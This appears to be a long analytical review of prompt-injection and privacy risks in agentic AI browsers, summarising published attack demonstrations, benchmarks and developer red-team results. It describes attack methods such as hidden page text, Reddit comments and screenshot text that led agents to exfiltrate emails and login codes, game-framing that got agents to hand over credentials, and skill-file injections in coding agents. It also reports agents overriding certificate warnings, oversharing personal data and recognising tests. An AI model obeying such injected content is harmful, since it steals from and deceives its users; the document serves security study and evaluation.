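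These results are good evidence that developers can control transfers between websites without making an agent much less capable. They are weaker evidence that SOPGuard can guarantee this control, because it relies on the model to report which information it used. When researchers tested attacks that told the model to give a false report, handwritten attacks had almost no effect, but attacks that a program refined over many attempts raised the violation rate slightly. SOPGuard also can't prevent harm within a single website. The paper's definition of a violation excludes transfers that the user approves, so the reported violation rate of zero doesn't measure how often people would approve a harmful transfer.

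### What confirmation requests cost the user

A confirmation request prevents the agent from taking an important step alone. It can work even when the model is completely fooled, as long as the request describes the action accurately and the user reads it. Some products ask before a fixed list of actions, some ask more often when the risk seems higher, and some return control of the browser to the user. Chrome asks before opening banking and medical sites and before signing in with a saved password, and it is designed to ask before making purchases or sending messages.

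Users have limited attention for permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. In each session, the software replaced one ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic safety check blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

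Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most confirmations with its automatic check, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. The decline over a session still suggests that frequent requests wear people down. In ordinary use, people approved 97% of the requests, but that alone is weak evidence of carelessness because most of the requests were probably safe.

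Smaller studies also found inattention. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak human review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that repeated approval among software practitioners may reflect habit or fatigue instead of trust, so a browser that learns from past approvals could make the effects of inattention worse.

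This evidence comes mainly from software work, where requests are frequent and often hard to understand. A request like "Pay 30 euros to change your booking?" is easier to judge than a line of code. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39% of the plans they were asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were surely about taste, not safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few meaningful decisions than to many small ones. If so, a browser that asks for approval only before payments, messages and transfers between sites may protect its user better than one that asks before every click.

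### What each side predicts

The two sides agree that some attacks will succeed. They differ on how far developers can reduce the number and the damage.

| Evidence | Structural argument | Case for tolerating some attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on released browsers | New attacks keep working after developers fix earlier ones | New attacks take more effort and achieve less |
| Repeated tries by an adaptive attacker | Success in many scenarios, given enough tries | Success remains rare even after many tries |
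| Newer models | Lower success rates, but no lasting zero | Large and continuing falls, including for unfamiliar attacks |
| Harm to real users | Serious breaches as use spreads, unless developers restrict what agents can do | Losses that stay small compared with the amount of use |

A fall in the per-attempt success rate is consistent with both the structural argument and the opposing one. Even zero successes in 1,000 independent attempts can't refute the structural argument, since the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Per-scenario rates against adaptive attackers are more informative. The opposing argument also depends on how much an attacker gains from a success. A success rate that is tolerable for injections that reword a summary would be intolerable for injections that empty a bank account. A lack of recorded thefts would be only modest evidence that attacks are tolerable,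 because criminals may not yet bother with products that few people use.

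## Attack demonstrations on released browsers

A successful attack on a released browser proves that an attacker can get into the user's accounts through that version. It doesn't show how often the attack works, because researchers usually publish the run that succeeded and rarely say how many attempts they made. It also doesn't show whether the attack still works after later updates.

In October 2025, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib's *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* described an attack on Opera's agentic browser that used text hidden in a web page. The user asked only for a summary of the page, but the agent also copied the user's email address from their Opera account and sent it to an outside server. Both researchers work for Brave, a rival browser company.

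The attack succeeded only 10% of the time when Opera repeated it. The company called the risk low, partly because a user would have to visit the malicious page and then give a suitable command. It released a fix on 20 October, the day its staff noticed the report, and Brave's attack then stopped working.

Opera argued that such an unreliable attack could not consistently threaten large numbers of users. But if 1,000 people asked for a summary of the page, a 10% success rate would still give the attacker about 100 email addresses. The low rate also makes the vulnerability easy to miss, because three test attempts would all fail 73% of the time (0.9³).

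### Information that crosses between websites

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) reports tests of seven browsers in late January and early February 2026. The two University of Washington researchers built harmless websites on which each page named different animals that a fictional Alice liked. To find out which pages an agent had read, they asked it which animals Alice liked. If an agent didn't do what they asked, they tried at least three times in fresh conversations. They recorded that an agent could do something if it succeeded once.

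They were most interested in embedded pages, where one website displays another site's page inside its own, as many do with advertisements. The same-origin policy stops the two pages from reading each other's content. The table lists ChatGPT Atlas twice because its Agent Mode could do more than its ordinary assistant.

| Product | Reads embedded pages from other sites | Reads open tabs from other sites | Types into pages for the user | Reads passwords shown as dots |
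|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Atlas, ordinary assistant | No | Only through chat memory | Only by switching to Agent Mode | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
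| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The researchers demonstrated a complete data theft on Atlas in Agent Mode. When the user asked for a summary of a page, the agent passed one website's content to another website, which sent it to the attacker's server. The attack worked in both directions between a page and a site embedded in it. The more worrying case is a malicious advertisement that steals from the page around it, such as the user's email. Stealing from an embedded site is harder, because websites that hold private information often refuse to be embedded or don't recognise the user's login when they are.

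Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same theft, since their agents could read embedded pages and type. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found no working prompt injection for these three, but they made only simple attempts. That result is probably weak evidence of Comet's security, because in the SOPGuard experiments Comet copied private information to another site in more than 60% of runs.

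The same access could let an attacker change another website as well as read it. Claude for Chrome can run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, inside any page the user opens. In one test, it followed instructions in an embedded page and altered the surrounding page, but only after the user confirmed. The test shows what the agent is able to do, but it was not a successful injection. On their summary page, Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution users against Claude for Chrome because of this ability.

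Chat memory creates a risk even without prompt injection. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed seven of Alice's animals, which it had gathered from earlier pages and conversations. Atlas and Gemini also combined information from past browsing. An agent that had read a scam page with a false phone number for the user's bank might later give that number in answer to an innocent question. The researchers did not carry out this attack, but they saw Atlas mix up which tab information had come from.

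Brave, Edge and Firefox kept websites apart better. Firefox gave the model only the main page's text, and only after the user pressed a button. Edge's Copilot seemed unable to detect embedded pages, although it was the only agent that freely read tabs from several sites at once. The three browsers were also much less useful as agents. None could fill in a text field, so none could have changed the dates of a hotel booking. It isn't always clear whether a limit came from the browser's design or the model's training, and limits that depend on training are less reliable. In early trials, Atlas's ordinary assistant sometimes included text from embedded pages in its summaries, but it consistently left this text out in the official tests.

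All the developers had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings and sent responses that the researchers call thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared. OpenAI's objection has some basis, because the paper describes the injection used against Atlas as simplified, and a real attacker might need a better one. But the researchers still found that Atlas gave its agent access to both websites' content and did not stop the agent from carrying it between them.

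"Browser agents aren't ready for the public," Kohlbrenner said in the University of Washington's announcement. Gifts from Microsoft, whose Edge was one of the more restricted products, helped fund the research. The test websites are public, so other researchers can check the results.

### Stealing a login code through a Reddit comment

Half a year earlier, Brave's researchers Chaikin and Kaul Sahib had demonstrated a complete attack in *Agentic Browser Security*. They hid instructions in a comment on Reddit, a discussion site, and asked Comet to summarise the page. The agent found the user's email address in their Perplexity account and a one-time login code in their Gmail, then posted both as a reply to the comment. Anyone who read the reply in time could have taken over the Perplexity account. The attacker only needed to be able to post a comment, and the user did nothing after asking for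 the summary.

In October 2025, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib described two more attacks in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. When a Comet user took a screenshot and asked a question about it, the agent followed instructions in the image that were too faint for most people to notice. Fellou, a smaller agentic browser, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones even when the user had only asked it to open the page, so filtering hidden text would not have protected its users.

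Brave had an interest in making its rivals' agents look unsafe, but it acknowledged that the problem affects every browser of this kind, and Opera confirmed that one of the attacks worked. Still, none of Brave's three posts gives a success rate, so they are weak evidence about which browser is safest.

### Ordinary scams and false settings

An attacker can also deceive an agent the way scammers deceive people. Guardio's *Scamlexity* (2025) reports three tests of Comet. Guardio sells security products to consumers, according to iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say*, and *Scamlexity* mentions the company's own scam detection.

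In one test, Guardio's researchers opened a fake Walmart shop and asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, the agent refused or asked the user to finish the checkout. In others, it entered the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. Guardio doesn't say how many runs ended each way. When the agent completed the purchase, it failed to notice what was wrong with the site, but it had not chosen the site itself. The user in this test had already arrived there, perhaps by following a misleading advertisement.

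Another test used an email made to look like it came from the bank Wells Fargo, with a link to a real phishing page, a fake login page that steals passwords. Comet marked the email as a task, opened the link and helped the user fill in the login form. The user never saw the sender's address, which might have made them suspicious. In the third test, hidden text on a fake CAPTCHA page caused the agent to press a button that downloaded a file. The file was harmless, and a malicious one would often do no damage until someone opened it.

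Only the CAPTCHA test involved prompt injection. In the other two tests, the agent was still trying to do what the user wanted, so controls on transfers between websites would not have prevented the loss. A confirmation request before payment might have prevented it, if the user had looked at the shop's address. Guardio tested no people for comparison, so its results show that Comet could fall for these scams, but not whether it did so more often than people do.

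LayerX demonstrated a different kind of deception, which it calls BioShocking, on six products: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Chrome extension. It tried to convince each agent that it was in a game where ordinary rules did not apply. All six agents then copied login credentials from a test account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and gave them to the attacker, and none treated this as a breach of its safety rules. The credentials were in a harmless text file LayerX had prepared.

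LayerX doesn't say which versions it tested or how many attempts it made on each. "Six out of six" is therefore a count of products, not an attack success rate, and each product could have resisted many attempts before one worked. The user also had to ask the agent to play a game on an unfamiliar website, which few people would do while logged in to an account with access to their employer's code. A more ordinary request might also work, but LayerX didn't test one.

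LayerX advertises its browser security platform alongside a follow-up post, Noa (2026), *New BioShocking attack manipulates AI browser into data theft*, but the post's main recommendation doesn't require buying the platform. LayerX argues that developers could have stopped the attack by making the agent ask for confirmation before it read anything from a logged-in account.

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the attacks on 24 June, but LayerX had told the developers about them between October 2025 and January 2026. The first successful attacks were therefore about five to eight months old when the article appeared.

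### Privacy problems that need no attacker

Ukani and colleagues looked for weaknesses that could harm a user's privacy even if nobody hijacked the agent. They took 15 measurements in five groups: the model and browser behind each agent, its warnings about dangerous websites, its protection against tracking, its responses to cookie and permission requests, and the personal details it gave away. In most tests of the agents' decisions, the researchers told the agent to find the cheapest shoes in a small test shop that linked to two other websites. One was an ordinary product page, and the other had a complication, such as a cookie notice or a form for entering an email address.

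The 30 problems are not equally serious. Seven are instances of one design choice: the model runs on a company's servers, and the user can't keep page content on their own device. The table also gives each product's total without that choice.

| Product | All problems | Without the remote model | What the other problems were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 7 | 6 | Outdated browser, missing warnings, undeletable browsing data, personal details shared |
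| Browser Use | 5 | 5 | Missing or ignored warnings, tracking, cookies and notifications accepted |
| ChatGPT Agent | 4 | 3 | No phishing warning, cookies accepted, personal details shared |
| Claude Computer Use | 4 | 3 | Cookies accepted, personal details shared |
| Amazon Nova Act | 4 | 3 | No phishing warning, tracking, cookies accepted |
| Claude for Chrome | 2 | 1 | Personal details shared |
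| Comet | 2 | 1 | No phishing warning |
| Google Project Mariner | 2 | 1 | No phishing warning |

The most serious leaks came from a test in which the researchers gave each agent details about a fictional user named Sarah. Some shops offered a discount for personal information, and others hid the price until the visitor provided it. Claude Computer Use and Director revealed Sarah's email address, login details, age, gender, sexual orientation and race. Director also gave her card number. Claude Computer Use said it would do the same, but a safeguard stopped it. Claude for Chrome gave only her age and postcode, and only when it couldn't see the price otherwise. The pages contained no hidden instructions, and the agents disclosed the information just by filling in forms.

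Models also overrode protections that still worked. A certificate is a website's proof of identity for an encrypted connection, and browsers warn users when they can't verify one. Browser Use displayed such a warning, but its model, a version of Claude Sonnet, clicked past it to finish looking for shoes. People can ignore the warning too, but Ukani and colleagues cite research in which most obeyed it.

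Ukani and colleagues found that six of the eight agents, including Comet, gave no warning about a test page on Google's list of dangerous websites. This casts doubt on Guardio's belief that Google's protection was active in Comet and that the fake shop and the phishing page got through because they weren't on the list. Comet might have opened both pages without a warning even if they had been listed.

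Comet and Claude for Chrome had few problems in this study, but the University of Washington tests found that both had the access an attacker needs. The results are compatible because Ukani and colleagues measured what an agent does on its own, with one point for each unsatisfactory measurement, while Roesner and Kohlbrenner looked at what an attacker could make it do. A product can inherit a good browser's privacy features and still give its agent too much access.

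### What developers did with the reports

The table shows what happened after Brave and LayerX reported their attacks. Guardio's report doesn't mention any notice to Perplexity or any fix.

| Product | Who reported it | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet (Reddit comment) | Chaikin and Kaul Sahib | 25 July 2025 | Fixed in part |
| Comet (screenshots) | Chaikin and Kaul Sahib | 1 October 2025 | No fix listed |
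| Comet (game) | LayerX | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| Fellou (visible text) | Chaikin and Kaul Sahib | 20 August 2025 | No fix listed |
| Fellou, Genspark and Sigma (game) | LayerX | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Opera Neon (hidden text) | Chaikin and Kaul Sahib | 14 October 2025 | Fixed on 20 October |
| ChatGPT Atlas (game) | LayerX | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Claude extension (game) | LayerX | 26 January 2026 | Attempted fix failed |

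These entries come mostly from the people who reported the attacks, and "fixed" may mean only that one version of an attack stopped working. Perplexity released a first fix for the Reddit attack within two days, but Brave's researchers found it incomplete the next day. The attack appeared to be fixed on 13 August. Brave published its account a week later, and further tests after that showed that Comet was still vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

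An unreliable attack makes a fix hard to confirm. If the Opera Neon attack really worked 10% of the time, an unfixed browser would withstand 28 attempts in a row about 5% of the time. Testers would need dozens of failed attempts to be reasonably confident in the fix, and Brave doesn't say how many attempts its researchers made.

Developers also disagree about what needs fixing. Ukani and colleagues reported the missing phishing warnings to six of them. Perplexity fixed the problem by early December 2025, Amazon paid a reward, and Google gave it the second-highest priority. OpenAI and Director's developer dismissed the report, and Browser Use did not respond. Director's developer also dismissed a report that its browser was 16 major versions behind, but had updated it about two weeks later.

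Publishing an attack may improve other companies' products too. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Kaul Sahib says OpenAI built several of Brave's recommendations into Atlas. Kaul Sahib has an interest in saying so, and whatever OpenAI adopted did not stop LayerX or the University of Washington researchers.

Some flaws are in the software around the model and are easier to repair. Google fixed one in Chrome's Gemini panel in early January 2026, after a report from Palo Alto Networks, which sells its own secure browser. In May, CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension allowed 'any' other plugin to hijack victims' AI* described a similar flaw in Anthropic's product. In September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in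 Chrome. An attacker who relies on an extension must first get it into the user's browser, which is harder than posting a comment. Developers can also block such attacks by strictly limiting which programs may send the agent commands.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated new injection attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. According to CTech, an attacker could steal information, take over accounts and gain control of a user's device. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reported that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough for an attack, and that the victim did not have to click on anything.

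Copilot's inclusion shows that the limits Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in Edge six months earlier may not apply to later versions or other attacks. The success against Comet, more than a year after Brave's first report, supports the structural argument's prediction that new attacks will keep working after developers fix earlier ones. That success doesn't show whether attacks have become harder to find, because demonstrations rarely include a record of failed attempts.

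## Controlled experiments on prompt injection

A controlled experiment counts failed attacks as well as successful ones. Testers give an agent an ordinary task on a site they control, plant an attacker's instructions where the agent will read them, and separately score whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

In the hotel example, the agent is asked to move a booking, and a guest review tells it to leak the user's email. The agent might do either, both or neither. If testers report only the attack success rate, an agent that fails to use the calendar and does neither looks as secure as one that moves the booking and ignores the review. Careful testers therefore also run the task without an attack, to find out whether the agent can do it at all.

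### Starting an attack and finishing it

In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested prompt injection on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers store code. They wrote 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on the user's account, and paired each with two easy user tasks, such as upvoting a post. They tried each pair with two forms of injection, for a total of 84 tests. The attacker could post comments like any other member but couldn't change the rest of the page. Some earlier experiments gave the attacker control of the whole website, which is less realistic, since someone who controls a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers without hijacking an agent.

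The researchers measured attacks in two ways. A language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether it had started working for the attacker. A program then checked the site to see whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal.

| Model | Started the attack | Completed the attack | Completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
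| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

The models ran in different harnesses, so the table isn't a fair ranking. GPT-4o-mini started more than half of the attacks but completed none. It probably couldn't operate the site well enough to finish them, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security by incompetence". It also completed only 30% of user tasks that the researchers had chosen to be easy.

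The o1 model started 85.7% of the attacks and finished 19.4% of those, so it completed 16.7% overall. A later model that started half as many but finished 80% of them would complete about 34%, twice as many as o1. An agent that gets better at recognising injections can therefore still do more damage if it also gets better at using websites.

The attacks in the table also mentioned the user's task, which an attacker on the open web usually doesn't know. In another comparison, the researchers added a warning about injections to the model's instructions. With this warning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet started carrying out 50.0% of the attacks that mentioned the task and 32.1% of those that didn't.

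Later papers don't always distinguish the rate of started attacks from the rate of completed attacks. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP for "attack success rates between 16% and 86%", which is the range for started attacks. A reader could easily conclude that attackers achieved their goals in up to 86% of tests, when the highest rate of completed attacks was 16.7%.

### No successes in 140 runs

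The models in WASP are now old. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, June 2026) tested whether the kinds of attack in earlier papers still worked on newer ones. Saban, of the AI evaluation company Patronus AI and the University of California, Berkeley, built eight small websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service. The benchmark has 24 multi-step tasks, six single-step tasks and 56 attacks that Saban wrote by hand. The attacks were meant to get private data, trigger an unauthorised action or make the agent stop. Software checked each run for signs that the agent had obeyed, such as a planted web address or identification number in its actions.

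The benchmark's 793 episodes, or runs of a single task, mostly involve older models. In 564 of them, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did single-step tasks, and about 6.5% of the attacks succeeded. Almost all of the successful attacks used false messages that the task was finished, which led the agent to stop early. Only 158 episodes tested the two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on tasks with several steps. Saban excluded 18 of these and found no successful attack in the other 140.

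Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in 24 runs, regardless of which of four versions of the developer's instructions it received before the user's request. One version encouraged it to follow notices on the page. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training, which is plausible, though there were only six runs per version on average.

Saban also ran a small automated search for stronger attacks, which cost about $10. It made five attempts for each combination of model, task and basic attack, and none of the 100 attempts succeeded. This result rules out only a very cheap automated attacker, and Saban expects a more powerful one might still succeed.

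The agents did worse in a further 50 runs, which Saban reports separately, using existing test pages where the attack appeared in a pop-up, an email or a chat message. They began to pursue the attacker's goal in one of the 30 pop-up runs and five of the 20 email and chat runs, or 12% overall. They never typed the planted credentials. But in most of these six runs the agent had tried to open an outside website and reached a login page, so the test's set-up may have prevented some thefts that the model would have carried out.

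### What zero successes can rule out

If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of no successes in 140 runs is (1 − p)^140. A common way to set an upper limit on p is to find the value for which this chance is only 2.5%:

(1 − p)^140 = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/140) = 0.0260, or 2.60%

This is the upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With the whole 5% at the upper end, the limit would be about 2.1%, close to the quick estimate of 3 divided by the number of runs.

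At a success rate of 2.60%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still succeed at least once about 93% of the time.

The limit is also somewhat optimistic. Four of the 140 runs contained no attack, which leaves 136, with 80 on Sonnet 4.6 and 56 on GPT-5.4. The separate limits are about 4.5% for Sonnet and 6.4% for GPT-5.4. Two attacks also succeeded in the 18 excluded runs, one on each model. The task was to read out a bank balance, and both agents stopped without doing so after a message claimed that the work was done. Saban excluded the task because the balance stored in the grading program was out of date. That fault would invalidate the score for the user's task, but both agents still obeyed the attacker. Including all 18 excluded runs gives a success rate of 2 in 158, or 1.3%, with an upper limit of 4.49%.

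Some of the resistance may also be due to incompetence, as in WASP. Forty of the runs used attacks modelled on earlier papers. In these runs, GPT-5.4 failed all ten of its email tasks because it ran out of steps, and the two models together completed the user's task in 28 of the 40. No attack succeeded in those 28 runs, which gives an upper limit of about 12% for the attack success rate.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent samples of the attacks an agent will face. Saban reused the same few dozen attacks across tasks and models, so the 140 runs contain much less variety than 140 different attacks would. Even a large set of attacks found by a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, may be mostly one attack repeated, as Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*. In the research Zorz describes, training on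 more attacks even left agents easier to hijack.

Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised you'd never know* reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. An attack counted as a success only if it also stayed hidden from the user. Against the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, a model would get through 140 independent attempts without a failure about half the time, so a test of that size can miss the vulnerability.

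### The same models as coding agents

Saban also tested Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as coding agents, where the attacks often worked. The attacker's instructions were in a skill file, a document that describes a procedure for a coding agent to follow. The user asked for something ordinary, such as saving recent changes to a project, but the file contained instructions to send secrets or a copy of the code to the attacker. Saban again wrote the attacks by hand.

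Sonnet 4.6 carried out the attacker's goal in 40 of 120 runs (33.3%), and GPT-5.4 did so in 227 of 340 (66.8%). A language model judged the runs. Saban checked some of its verdicts by hand and agreed with at least 90% of them.

Against Sonnet 4.6, one attack worked in all 40 of its runs and the other two never worked in 80 runs, a difference that the average hides. An attacker who could test them in advance would use the one that always works. For GPT-5.4, the strongest attack worked in 79 of 100 runs. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, recommend reporting the worst case and the variation between runs as well as the average.

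Saban argues that developers have trained these models mainly against attacks placed in web pages, which researchers have studied heavily, and that the resistance doesn't carry over to other uses. The results support this, but the comparison is imperfect because the attacks and the grading also differ. In addition, a coding agent is supposed to follow a skill file, whereas most text on a web page is only information. Saban answers, correctly, that in both cases an attacker is using untrusted material to override a well-meaning user, but a model still has more reason to trust the skill file. Saban's published collection has 54 attacks of this kind, but the averages cover only three for Sonnet and six for GPT-5.4, so they may not represent the whole collection.

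The coding results matter most for browser agents that can do more than browse. Some desktop products combine a browser with access to files and code, and a low attack success rate on web pages doesn't show how the same model handles instructions in a downloaded file.

### An audit of earlier papers

Earlier researchers reported high success rates for prompt injection, but current models resist it well in a browser. Saban examined six papers: WASP, RL-Hammer, TRAP, RedTeamCUA, MUZZLE and a study of deceptive pop-ups. The table gives Saban's findings on whether other researchers could still repeat the tests.

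| Paper | Reported success rate | Are the models still available? | Is the attack text public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | 58.3% (attacks started) on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | No |
| RL-Hammer | 98% on GPT-4o, 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o only, as an older model | No |
| TRAP | 25% average over six models | Some | No |
| RedTeamCUA | 42.9% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One of the two | No |
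| MUZZLE | "High" | Some | No |
| Pop-ups | 86% on GPT-4o | As an older model | In part |

Saban makes three criticisms. The highest rates often come from models that developers have since retired. Researchers often describe an attack without publishing its text, so others can't reproduce the result from the paper. The best-known figure from a paper is often the one for its most vulnerable model. For example, RL-Hammer's 98% is much better known than its 26%. TRAP's rates ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

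The audit is useful, but parts of it are wrong or overstated. Saban writes that four of the six papers combine a retired model with unpublished attack text, but only WASP gets a plain "no" on both counts in the audit's table. That entry is also doubtful, because Evtimov and colleagues published their code and data. Newer models weren't always safer. RedTeamCUA reported a higher attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

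Saban attributes the high rates mainly to some researchers using software to refine the wording of their attacks, and says that models resist ordinary human wording much better. This may be true of RL-Hammer, but it can't explain the high rates in WASP, whose attacks were simple and written by people. The models in WASP were probably easier to fool. Anthropic also found a large improvement between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 in its own tests. Running the new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have helped separate the effect of better models from that of weaker attacks. Saban had planned to do this, but Anthropic had withdrawn the model by then.

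### Successful attacks on current models

In November 2026, *FrontierBreach*, by the AI security and vendor risk company PromptArmor, reported successful attacks on all 22 models it tested, including some of the newest. (Academic researchers developed the injection detector that is also called PromptArmor.) The tasks come from GDPval, a collection of professional assignments, and include analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor added attacks based on ones its staff had found in real systems, with goals such as stealing data, installing ransomware or tampering with a company's systems. The table shows seven of the models.

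| Model | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ± 2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ± 2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ± 3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ± 4.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ± 5.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ± 6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ± 4.0 points |

The gap between Grok 4.5 and the leading models is far too large to be chance. The order near the top is less certain because the intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap. The test uses five tries per task (k = 5), and an attack that works once will often work again, so intervals that treat the tries as independent are too narrow. The rates could also be per scenario instead of per attempt, in which case a 10% rate might mean that a single try succeeds only about 2% of the time.

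PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, and it advertises the benchmark as having the highest attack success rates on leading models. A test designed to find the strongest attacks is useful to a company that expects determined attackers, but it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary web page will hijack an agent.

The apparent conflict between FrontierBreach and Saban's browser tests may come from differences in their models, tasks and attacks. They have no model in common, since PromptArmor didn't include Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 in FrontierBreach. FrontierBreach uses long office assignments, while Saban used short errands on simple websites. FrontierBreach's attacks come from a company that looks for working attacks professionally, whereas Saban rewrote published ideas by hand. Results can also differ widely between settings for the same model. GPT-5.4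 resisted the attacks in Saban's web pages, but two thirds of the coding attacks succeeded against it.

FrontierBreach contradicts the broader claim that leading models no longer fall for prompt injection. Saban doesn't make that claim, and warns readers not to cite the browser benchmark as evidence that agents are safe to use. Running PromptArmor's attacks on Saban's two models in a browser would be the best way to find out how much of the gap comes from the attacks.

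Another test of office agents found much higher failure rates. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight models in 147 scenarios for the AI safety company Alice, and every model failed in most of them. Two companies testing office agents within a few months of each other got very different rates, which suggests that the choice of scenarios and the definition of failure matter at least as much as the choice of model.

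### How injection tests mislead

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks and found that 24 measure only safety, so an agent that did nothing could get a perfect score. *SecFid* measures both security and fidelity, meaning how faithfully a model still carries out its task. In its tests, a defence called SecAlign raised Llama 3.3 70B's security score from 47.8% to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity score from 96.5% to 71.0%.

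A model's rank on one safety test may also be a poor predictor of its rank on another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. They found a W of 0.10, below the average of 0.25 for four random rankings, so there was no sign of agreement. Only two of the four benchmarks test prompt injection, which weakens the result as evidence against injection tests. The others test whether agents obey harmful requests from users and whether they break rules to reach a target. A model could easily be good at one of these and bad at another. The result is still a good reason not to treat any single score as a measure of how safe an agent is.

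Most of the tests are also far from real use. Li and colleagues classify 34 of the 40 benchmarks as sandboxed, meaning the agent works in an isolated environment. They classify only WASP as live, and even it uses copies of websites. An agent may notice that a site is artificial. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite a web research test in which agents worked out that they were being tested and searched online for the test's specification. In Saban's benchmark, the planted web addresses all ended in ".test", which real websites can't use. A model that noticed this might have been more suspicious than on a real site, though there is no evidence that this happened.

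Fixed collections of attacks also go out of date. Abdelnabi and colleagues, who write mainly about agents that look for software flaws, compare these collections to intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s, which were obsolete within two years but stayed in use for over a decade. Once developers have trained a model on published attacks, a low success rate may show only that the model recognises those attacks. Saban suspects that this is partly why the handwritten attacks failed. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping one fixed set of tasks, to compare models over the years, and adding another that changes regularly.

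Tests can also end too early to detect the harm. Most check what the agent does, but an attacker may only need it to give the user bad advice. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in product and service descriptions to make an assistant promote them. The assistant took no forbidden action, and the user made the final choice. In one of three test environments, the share of simulated users who approved the promoted option rose by an average of 77.4 percentage points, though real users may be harder to persuade. A test that checked only for stolen data or unauthorised purchases would have recorded no successful attack.

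## Red-team tests run by developers

Developers can attack a model before its release, switch off its safeguards to see how much each one helps, and read the agent's reasoning when an attack succeeds. Outside researchers usually can't do these things. Anthropic publishes the most detailed results for browser agents, mostly in its system cards, the documents it releases with new models.

### Anthropic's browser results

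The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded. For the 2026 models, it shows results with "thinking" on, meaning the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Published | Model or product | Attacks | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | First Chrome extension | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 tries per scenario | 8.0% | 1.4% |
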